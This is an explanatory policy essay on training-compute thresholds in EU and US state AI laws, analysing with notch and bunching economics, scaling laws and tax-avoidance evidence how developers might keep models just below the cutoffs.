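# Compute thresholds in AI regulation: how numeric cutoffs invite avoidance, and how rules can be designed against it

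## What compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much computation a developer used to train an artificial intelligence model. A developer whose model exceeds the cutoff has to do things like notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and report accidents, while one whose model stays under it has few or no duties under that law. The European Union's AI Act sets two such thresholds, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one for "frontier models", roughly the largest general-purpose models of the day. A 2023 US executive order also set one, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

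Legislators worry that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Nobody can measure that risk before the model exists, and measuring it afterwards is hard. The amount of arithmetic used in training is easier to measure, since anyone with the training records can count the operations. Legislators therefore use that count as a proxy for risk, which means a developer close to the threshold can change its legal position by changing the count.

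### Counting the arithmetic of training

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, computers run text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), measure how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. This takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the way computers store numbers with fractional parts), and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

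FLOP per second measures a chip's speed rather than a total number of operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and at that speed can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About 53,000 of these chips could therefore perform 10^25 operations in a week, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real clusters never run at their full rated speed, so a developer would need more chips or more weeks.

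For most language models a developer can estimate the total without any records from the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change costs about four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

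6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the higher EU threshold and a little over a third of the threshold in the American state laws. The model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would fall outside California's frontier law.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for large "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. They also apply it to some real but unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission preferred a compute threshold to a limit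 on model size because compute reflects both size and data.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and half of that in practice, which gives about 10^23 operations. Developers may use either method or another, as long as they believe the estimate is right to within 30 percent. That margin is generous for a sharp cutoff, because a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true total is slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

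### The laws and their numbers

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The AI Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and the wide range of tasks they can perform, but gives no figure, which makes it hard for a firm to tell whether it has duties. The Commission therefore supplied an indicative criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. Its officials chose the value because developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data. They had proposed a different value for consultation, and changed it after dropping examples that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP still falls outside the definition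 because it can only transcribe, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP falls within it if it turns out to be broadly capable.

The higher threshold is in the statute itself. Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026), a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers book their computing well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. A developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and a promise of good safeguards does not count as a reason. Its duties continue while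 the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also officially designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

These rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change the 10^25 threshold.

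The American state laws set a threshold ten times higher and make it a sharper cutoff. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run on which it intends to use that much compute, so its duties can begin before it reaches the threshold. The law contains no presumption that a developer could rebut, and it does not let officials designate a smaller model. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations therefore falls outside the definition, whatever it can do. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that California's governor signed the bill on 29 September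 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's threshold is now nearly the same as California's, but its first version was different. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the RAISE Act as the governor first signed it, when a frontier model needed both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A separate branch covered cheaper models distilled from frontier ones, meaning trained on a stronger model's outputs. The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. The amending bill, in the New York State Senate's text, repealed the first version outright, and the new definition of a frontier model, which IRMI quotes, follows California's 10^26.

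Illinois came third, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the duties begin only in 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms the 10^26 threshold and notes that the Act requires an annual independent audit of large developers, which neither California nor New York does.

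| Instrument | Number | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus output of language, or of images or video from text | Indication that the model is general-purpose: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
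| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection; for large developers also a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
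| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties; for large developers also published safety protocols | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties; for large developers also a safety framework and yearly audits | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
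| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government, reports on security and on safety testing | Revoked January 2025 |

Executive Order 14110, in the last row, which President Biden issued in October 2023, is no longer in force, but it was the first to use the figure that state legislators later adopted. As Heim and Koessler summarise it, a company developing a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about current and planned work, report how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief would need to run the model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also required reporting on large computing clusters. That threshold was set in operations per second, so it applied to owning fast machines, regardless of any particular training run.

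The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year since 2010, and at that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in roughly twenty months. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 as of June 2025, from 12 developers, the first of them GPT-4 in March 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models were above 10^26 in mid-2026, but that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covers one or two laboratories when legislators draft it can therefore cover a good part of the industry a few years later. European governments have pressed for an update to the 10^25 threshold, but the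 Commission had not committed to one as of April, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

### Why legislators chose a number

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anybody acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, they leave a judge or an official to settle the content afterwards. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to investigate up front. Standards take more work to follow and enforce because everybody has to guess how an official will later see things, and the official has to decide case by case. Kaplow therefore argued that rules look better the more often a law applies, since the lawmakers' initial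 work saves everybody else work each time.

That argument alone makes a weaker case for a compute rule than one might expect, because a regulator with a decent staff could assess each of the twelve developers' models individually for danger. A compute rule mostly saves work for the far larger number of companies and university groups that need to be sure they are outside it. The European Commission gives this as its reason for the 10^23 indication, saying it wanted conditions that are "simple to check" for the many actors who have to ask the question. If the harm in view is a catastrophe, a regulator also needs a way to pick out models while developers are still training them, because a judgement made after it happens is of little use.

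Lawmakers used a precise rule only to decide who is covered. The duties of covered developers are mostly standards, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risk or publishing a framework that describes how the company handles catastrophic risk. John Bailey defends that approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Because the duties are vague and the compute threshold that triggers them is precise, a developer that wants to avoid the duties will naturally focus on the threshold.

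Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that training compute is the best measure now available for a first screening of models. They start from scaling laws, the empirical finding that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, which tend to go with greater capability. More capable models are more useful to criminals. They also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so failures do more damage. Each step is a tendency with exceptions, and compute is less closely tied to risk than to prediction error.

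The practical half of their argument seems stronger. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. A regulator using capability tests would have to wait until there was a model to test, and one using the number of users would have to wait until release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms without anyone having to define a small firm.

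California's legislators evidently wanted the same properties. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple it is to determine this, and whether someone else can verify it. A direct measure of dangerousness would have trouble meeting any of these criteria.

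Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless, while some trained with little could be dangerous. Techniques applied after the main training run can also improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve as an initial filter. Models that cross it should get a regulator's attention, and their developers should have to examine them to determine which safeguards they need. They would also allow precautionary safeguards to apply at the threshold, provided that developers can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk well enough and warned that fixed thresholds would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her criticism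 doesn't reflect how regulators use the threshold.

The reply is fair for models above the threshold. Developers can contest the presumption under the European rule, and California mostly requires disclosure, so wrongly including a harmless model imposes only a modest burden. The reply is less convincing for models below the threshold, because a filter can miss a dangerous model and no later examination corrects the error. California's legislators acknowledged this in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

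### What happens when someone has a reason to move the number

Heim and Koessler also count resistance to circumvention among the advantages of compute. They argue that a developer that cuts its training compute to get under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model, so the law loses little. They specify that this comparison holds the architecture and training algorithm fixed, but developers change both all the time, for good commercial reasons. Heim and Koessler treat the resulting gains as the slow progress of a whole field and not as circumvention. This seems right as a description of the field, but it leaves open what one developer would do if it were just below a threshold and had several ways to improve its model, only some of which added to its compute count.

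The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials start using it for control. Compute and capability moved together in the past because developers bought compute to get capability, and their only reason to use less was to save money. A legal duty tied to compute gives some developers another reason to lower the count, but no reason to lower capability. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses methods that need little compute but improve the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The model now performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and remains under the European threshold. The scaling laws still hold, but a regulator can infer less about capability from the compute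 count, especially for models just below the cutoff, where the regulator most needs the inference.

A model's reported compute can fall just below a threshold because of several kinds of conduct, including avoidance and evasion. A California developer that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations might stop at 9.5 × 10^25 on its lawyers' advice. This is avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's affairs to stay outside a rule. If the developer instead finished the run and recorded a false total, that would be evasion, which means unlawfully hiding or misreporting facts that would bring it under the rule. A European developer that crosses 10^25 and deliberately conceals this from the Commission is also evading, and the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company.

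Threshold gaming is defined by risk, so it only partly matches that legal distinction. A developer games a threshold when it changes the measured number to escape a duty without a matching change in the risk. The false record is gaming because the model is as dangerous as before. The early stop may not be gaming if the developer accepts a weaker model, since the risk has fallen along with the count, and a legislator might be content with that. If the developer instead recovers the lost capability in a way the law does not count, the early stop is gaming even though it is still lawful.

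Ordinary efficiency gains can also bring a model below the threshold. The developer's researchers may find a cleaner dataset or a better training method, so that 9 × 10^25 operations give the results they had expected from 1.1 × 10^26. They would have made that change without the law, because it saves money. As in a case of gaming, the model is below the threshold and no less risky, but the developer did nothing to escape a duty. A regulator who knows only the figure of 9 × 10^25 cannot tell this developer from one that aimed for it.

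## Why a cutoff changes behaviour near it

A developer has a reason to stay just below a cutoff when giving up some compute would burden it less than the duties would. This condition is easiest to meet for a developer that planned to land slightly above the cutoff, because it can give up very little compute and escape the same duties as a developer that gives up a lot.

### The cost of crossing

More training compute makes a model better and so more profitable, but chips and electricity cost money, and past some point another unit of compute costs more than it earns. Without a rule, a developer would stop at that point, Ĉ. If a legislature sets a threshold C* below Ĉ, every developer that crosses it incurs a fixed cost F. F includes every cost of being covered by the rule, such as evaluations, lawyers, a delayed launch and the risk of a fine. This simple model assumes that F is the same whether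 a developer crosses the threshold by 1 percent or by a factor of five.

The developer then has two sensible options. It can train with Ĉ and pay F, or stop at C* and avoid F. If it used an amount of compute between the two, it would still pay F but get a weaker model than it would with Ĉ. So it stops at C* if the profit it loses by stopping is less than F.

That lost profit is small near the line. By definition, the last bit of compute before Ĉ was barely worth buying, so the developer can cut it almost for free. The next cut costs a little more, and the one after that more again. A quadratic captures this pattern:

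profit lost ≈ ½ × k × x², where x = ln(Ĉ/C*)

For small gaps, x is roughly the percentage by which the plan exceeds the line, so a plan 10 percent above it gives an x of about 0.1. The constant k, in dollars, measures how fast profit falls as the developer moves away from its preferred amount. Setting the lost profit equal to F gives the widest gap that is worth closing:

x = √(2F/k)

The table shows the results for some illustrative values. Each cell gives how far a developer's plan can exceed the cutoff before the developer prefers to cross it rather than scale back.

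| Cost of crossing, F | k = $1 billion | k = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | about 10% | about 3% |
| $20 million | about 22% | about 7% |
| $50 million | about 37% | about 10% |

If F is $5 million and k is $1 billion, a developer that had planned to use 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP would lose about $3 million by stopping at the European threshold of 10^25. That is less than F, so it stops there. A developer that had planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would lose about $17 million by stopping, so it exceeds the threshold and pays F.

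The zone's width grows with the square root of F, so making compliance ten times as expensive widens it only about threefold. Lowering F narrows the zone but doesn't eliminate it. If a legislature cut F a hundredfold, from $5 million to $50,000, the zone would still be a tenth as wide. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, derived a similar relationship for income taxes, in which the change in a taxpayer's earnings grows with the square root of the jump in the tax rate.

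These results hold only near the threshold, because almost any smooth profit curve is approximately quadratic close to its peak but can take any shape further away. For a developer that had planned to use ten times C*, the formula gives a loss of about $2.7 billion, but there is no reason to believe that number. Even the 37 percent figure stretches the approximation somewhat.

F is small compared with what the largest laboratories spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and an F of $50 million is about half of 1 percent of that. Such a company may still have reason to stay below the cutoff, because the profit it would lose by shrinking one training run slightly can be less than F.

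### Notches and kinks

Economists call this kind of cutoff a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) defines notches in taxation as places where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in the tax due. At a kink, the tax starts to rise faster but does not jump. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the research on both, describes a notch as a break in the level of a person's options and a kink as a break in their slope.

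A kink for AI developers could be a fee that replaces F, starts at zero at the line and rises by $500,000 for each further 1 percent of compute. With k at $1 billion, developers that had planned to exceed the line by more than about 5 percent would trim their compute by about 5 percent, and those that had planned to exceed it by less would stop at the line. Some developers with larger plans would end up just above the line, so there would be no gap in the distribution.

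A notch does produce a gap. Developers with plans up to about 10 percent over the line all drop back to it. A developer whose plan is 12 percent over pays the $5 million and trains as it had intended, because paying F once doesn't raise the price of the rest of its compute. If all developers had the same F and k, an outsider would see a spike just below the line and no models between the line and about 10 percent over it.

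In practice, the range just above a cutoff is never quite empty. Kleven and Waseem studied Pakistani income tax records from 2006 to 2008, when moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, not only on the part above the cutoff. Some people just over a cutoff could therefore have taken home more money by working a little less, yet about 90 percent of wage earners in those ranges stayed where they were, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, mainly that many people did not understand the tax schedule or pay attention to it.

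Even with those frictions, the notches produced large spikes. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead. The spikes at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant ones. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found a similarly weak response to kinks in American tax returns. Taxpayers bunched only at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage subsidy for low earners, and at the income where tax liability begins.

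The compute thresholds in force today are notches, the type of cutoff that gives the strongest incentive to stay below it. Frictions are probably also weaker for AI developers than for Pakistani wage earners. A company that books its chips months ahead and employs lawyers is unlikely to overlook a cutoff, and it can adjust a run's compute by changing how much text it trains on.

### What stopping short does to the model

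Profits are mostly private, but published scaling laws give a rough idea of how much worse a model gets when its developer stops early. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a single formula to the results:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. P and D are the parameter and token counts, as before, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers estimated. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word will follow "my sister's name is". The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and more compute can shrink both. One comes from the model's limited number of parameters, and the other from the limited amount of text it saw.

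If a developer splits its compute C optimally between parameters and text, the two terms of the reducible loss fall at the same rate, and their sum is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β).

The size of that exponent depends on whose estimates are used. Hoffmann and colleagues' values, 0.3392 for α and 0.2849 for β, give 0.155. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked those values by recovering 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The new fit gave 0.3478 for α and 0.3658 for β, for an exponent of 0.178. The re-estimate is probably better, because the original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The original formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods implied about 20, which was also roughly the ratio used for its flagship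 model, Chinchilla.

The choice of exponent hardly matters here. A developer that stops at 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^25 raises the reducible loss by 4 to 5 percent (a factor of 1.3^0.155 or 1.3^0.178). If it uses only a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have used, the reducible loss rises by 43 to 51 percent.

Scaling laws support Heim and Koessler's point that cutting compute to escape a rule weakens the model, but the effect can be small. If a developer cuts training compute from 1.3 × 10^25 to 10^25 operations, the model becomes slightly worse at predicting text, and the public loses the benefit of all the duties that would have applied to the larger one.

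These percentages are extrapolations. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the European threshold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the same formula and found that its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models grew. Loss is also not the same as capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

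A developer that stays below the cutoff can recover the performance it gives up by waiting, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an older estimate that the compute required halves every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. At a threefold rate, a developer that used 1.3 times less compute to stay below the cutoff would have to wait about three months, and one that used ten times less would have to wait about two years.

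Newer estimates are mostly higher, and very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about tenfold by one method, but the individual results range from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of two- to sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

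| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to make up a gap of 1.3 | Time to make up a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4½ months | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | 3 months | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold | 6 weeks | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 3½ weeks | 7 months |

The pace may have picked up since Ho wrote. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that since early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code had been falling about seven times faster than in the years before. That trend may reflect larger training runs as well as better methods, so it can't simply replace the rates in the table.

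The sacrifice is larger than the table shows, for two reasons. Competitors benefit from the same progress, so a developer that stops six weeks short stays about six weeks behind them. Some of the progress may also be available only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute, and a developer that kept its runs under a fixed line for years would miss part of such gains. Ho suspects that better data explains more of the recent improvement, since models got better over the past year without much growth in training compute. If he is right, a developer could stay under the line for quite a while and still improve its models.

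Even so, the two columns describe very different decisions. A company might well accept a delay of some weeks to avoid a set of legal duties. But falling a year behind its competitors would be ruinous for a leading laboratory, and no compliance cost in the present laws looks large enough to justify that.

### Compute as a cost that firms already want to cut

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute is an unusually poor basis for a cutoff. A rule that applies to large banks gives a bank a reason to stay small, but companies generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is an expense that developers try to reduce even without a law, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball points out that Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, had beaten the original GPT-4 within about a year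 using roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

In the notch model, Ĉ already reflects the price of compute. A developer that has settled on Ĉ has cut all the compute it thought not worth the money, and the loss of ½kx² from cutting further is net of the savings on chips. The high price of compute therefore does not by itself make a further cut any easier. Ball's contrast with firm size also holds only for some measures of size. Firms want more revenue and more assets, but employees are a cost, just as chips are, and many laws set cutoffs by number of employees.

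His point about substitutes is stronger. AI developers regularly find ways to make the same model with less compute, whereas a company can rarely make the same profit on less revenue. A developer with a good substitute loses less by stopping at the line, which in the model means a smaller k. If k falls from $1 billion to $250 million, the zone for a $5 million cost widens from about 10 to about 22 percent. The law also raises the reward for finding a substitute, since a method that brings a model under the line saves F as well as the cost of the chips. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes a related point, warning that developers might game the number instead of dealing with the risks. It lists cleaner data, fine-tuning and distillation among the ways to improve a model without a matching increase in compute.

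However, developers can use efficiency gains to train a better model with the same compute instead of using less compute, and at the frontier they have mostly done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year, while methods also became much more efficient.

There are recent exceptions. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on a range of tests, according to the same report. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and he credited much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

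Ball's argument therefore explains well why a fixed threshold may miss more and more capable models. It gives weaker support for predicting that developers will cluster just below the threshold, because a company that cuts compute only to save money has no reason to stop there.

### Which developers face a live choice

The threshold does not change most developers' plans. A university group training with 10^22 FLOP will not come near it, and a laboratory planning to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP will not drop to 10^26 to save $50 million. Only developers planning to train slightly above the threshold have reason to consider using less compute, and how much they would save depends on the obligations they already have.

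Many duties under the American state laws apply to the company rather than to each model. Once one of its models crosses California's threshold, a large developer must publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, whatever the size of its next model. A second model above the threshold mainly adds another transparency report. Suppose that $45 million of a $50 million compliance cost is for the company as a whole and $5 million is for each model. With k at $1 billion, a newcomer would shrink a planned model to stay below the threshold if the plan was up to 37 percent above it, but a company that already has a covered model would do so only up to about 10 percent. European duties such as evaluation and risk assessment apply to each model with systemic risk, so a company saves more in Europe by keeping a second model below the threshold, although it can reuse its staff and procedures.

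A laboratory can easily have models on both sides of a threshold. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov read McCandlish's statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above 10^26 and several of its Opus models being below it. This is a guess, but if it is right, Anthropic would gain little in California from keeping one more Opus model below the threshold.

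F also depends on revenue. A start-up near California's compute threshold has a smaller F than a company above the state's $500 million revenue line. The strongest incentive to stay below the compute threshold falls on a high-revenue company that has never trained a model above 10^26 and is planning its first. Europe's compute threshold is ten times lower, so the company with the strongest incentive there can be much smaller.

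Growth weakens the incentive further. A developer whose planned runs grow fivefold a year passes through the 37 percent zone in about ten weeks and the 10 percent zone in about three. It will rarely have more than one model there, and its next one will probably cross the line anyway. Stopping short delays the cost of compliance by one generation of models, which is worth much less than avoiding it permanently. But a developer with a fixed budget may face the same choice with every model it trains.

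### How economists measure bunching

We can learn more about developers' motives from many models than from a single model just below a threshold. Ordinary efficiency gains would spread models smoothly across the threshold, whereas avoidance would cluster them just below it. Economists call this clustering "bunching" and first learned to measure it in tax records.

Kleven and Waseem sorted taxpayers into narrow income bands and counted the people in each. They set aside the bands around the cutoff, where behaviour may have changed, and fitted a smooth curve to the counts in the others. They then extended the curve across the omitted bands to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the cutoff. The bunching is the excess of real taxpayers over the curve just below the cutoff, and the missing mass is the shortfall just above it.

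The same steps would work for AI models. Suppose the smooth curve predicts ten models in each 10 percent step of training compute near the line, but researchers count twenty in the step just below and none in the step just above. The excess of ten equals the number predicted for one step, so developers who would otherwise have trained models up to about 10 percent above the line have stayed below it, and x is about 0.1. Rearranging the earlier formula gives F/k = ½x² = 0.005. If k is $1 billion, crossing costs $5 million. From the counts alone, an outsider could estimate only the cost of crossing relative to the value of compute, and would have to get k from another source.

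Frictions make a cutoff's effect on behaviour look smaller than it is. Kleven and Waseem correct for this by measuring how many people stayed in the range above the cutoff where moving below it would have left them better off in every way. If half of the people there failed to move, the researchers double the measured bunching. They can find that range from the tax schedule alone. Finding it for AI models would require data on developers' profits, because a developer with a model just above the line may have overlooked the rule or may have found the extra compute worth the cost.

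The method also relies heavily on the smooth curve. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) showed that if the underlying distribution could have any shape, researchers can't infer how strongly people respond to a tax from the amount of bunching, because incomes might have clustered at that point anyway. This is a concern for compute because the legal thresholds are round numbers. A developer might set a budget of 10^25 FLOP simply because it is a round number. The Pakistani taxpayers clustered at round incomes in a similar way, and Kleven and Waseem had to correct for this separately.

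A spike near a cutoff doesn't by itself distinguish avoidance from evasion. Saez found that the bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit came solely from the self-employed, and that a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' reported earnings with what employers reported paying them, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings. For AI training, cloud companies' billing records could provide a similar check on what developers report.

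A count near the cutoff can miss effects further away. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, found that a Finnish payroll-tax notch left fewer firms even at more than eight times the cutoff. A firm that limits its growth one year starts the next year smaller, and the shortfall builds up. This probably applies less to training compute, because a developer can choose the size of each run afresh. But a company that earned less from a weaker model may have less to spend on the next one.

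## Revenue and size cutoffs

Economists' best evidence on avoidance comes from laws with cutoffs based on employees, sales or market value, because tax offices and stock exchanges record those numbers for thousands of firms. With that much data, researchers can see a cluster just below a cutoff that would be hard to detect among a few dozen AI models. Firms may cluster there because they actually stay smaller or because they underreport their size, and it is often hard to tell which. California's frontier AI law also has a size cutoff, at $500 million in annual revenue.

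### French firms at 49 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the labour ministry a detailed monthly report on its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

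*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) studied the response using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year. Its main estimates come from manufacturers in 2000. The number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

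The researchers estimated the law's cost from the whole distribution of firm sizes. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so the number of firms at each size falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In France the line breaks near 50 employees. There are too many firms with about 46 to 49 employees and too few with 50 to about 59, then the line resumes with the same slope but at a lower level. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would explain the bulge and the gap, while the lower line beyond them suggests a cost that larger firms bear for every worker.

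Garicano and his colleagues put that cost at 2.3 percent of wages. To their surprise, they also estimated a negative fixed cost, a saving worth about 0.94 of one worker's annual pay. They suggest that the required paperwork may help firms manage their staff better. For a firm that hires its fiftieth worker, the net cost is

50 × 0.023 − 0.94 ≈ 0.21 of a worker's annual pay

At the average wage in their data, this is about €6,700 a year, and each further worker adds about €730. The French cutoff is therefore a small notch followed by a kink. The 2.3 percent figure depends heavily on how quickly a firm's returns are assumed to diminish as it grows. It ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 percent across the values the researchers tried.

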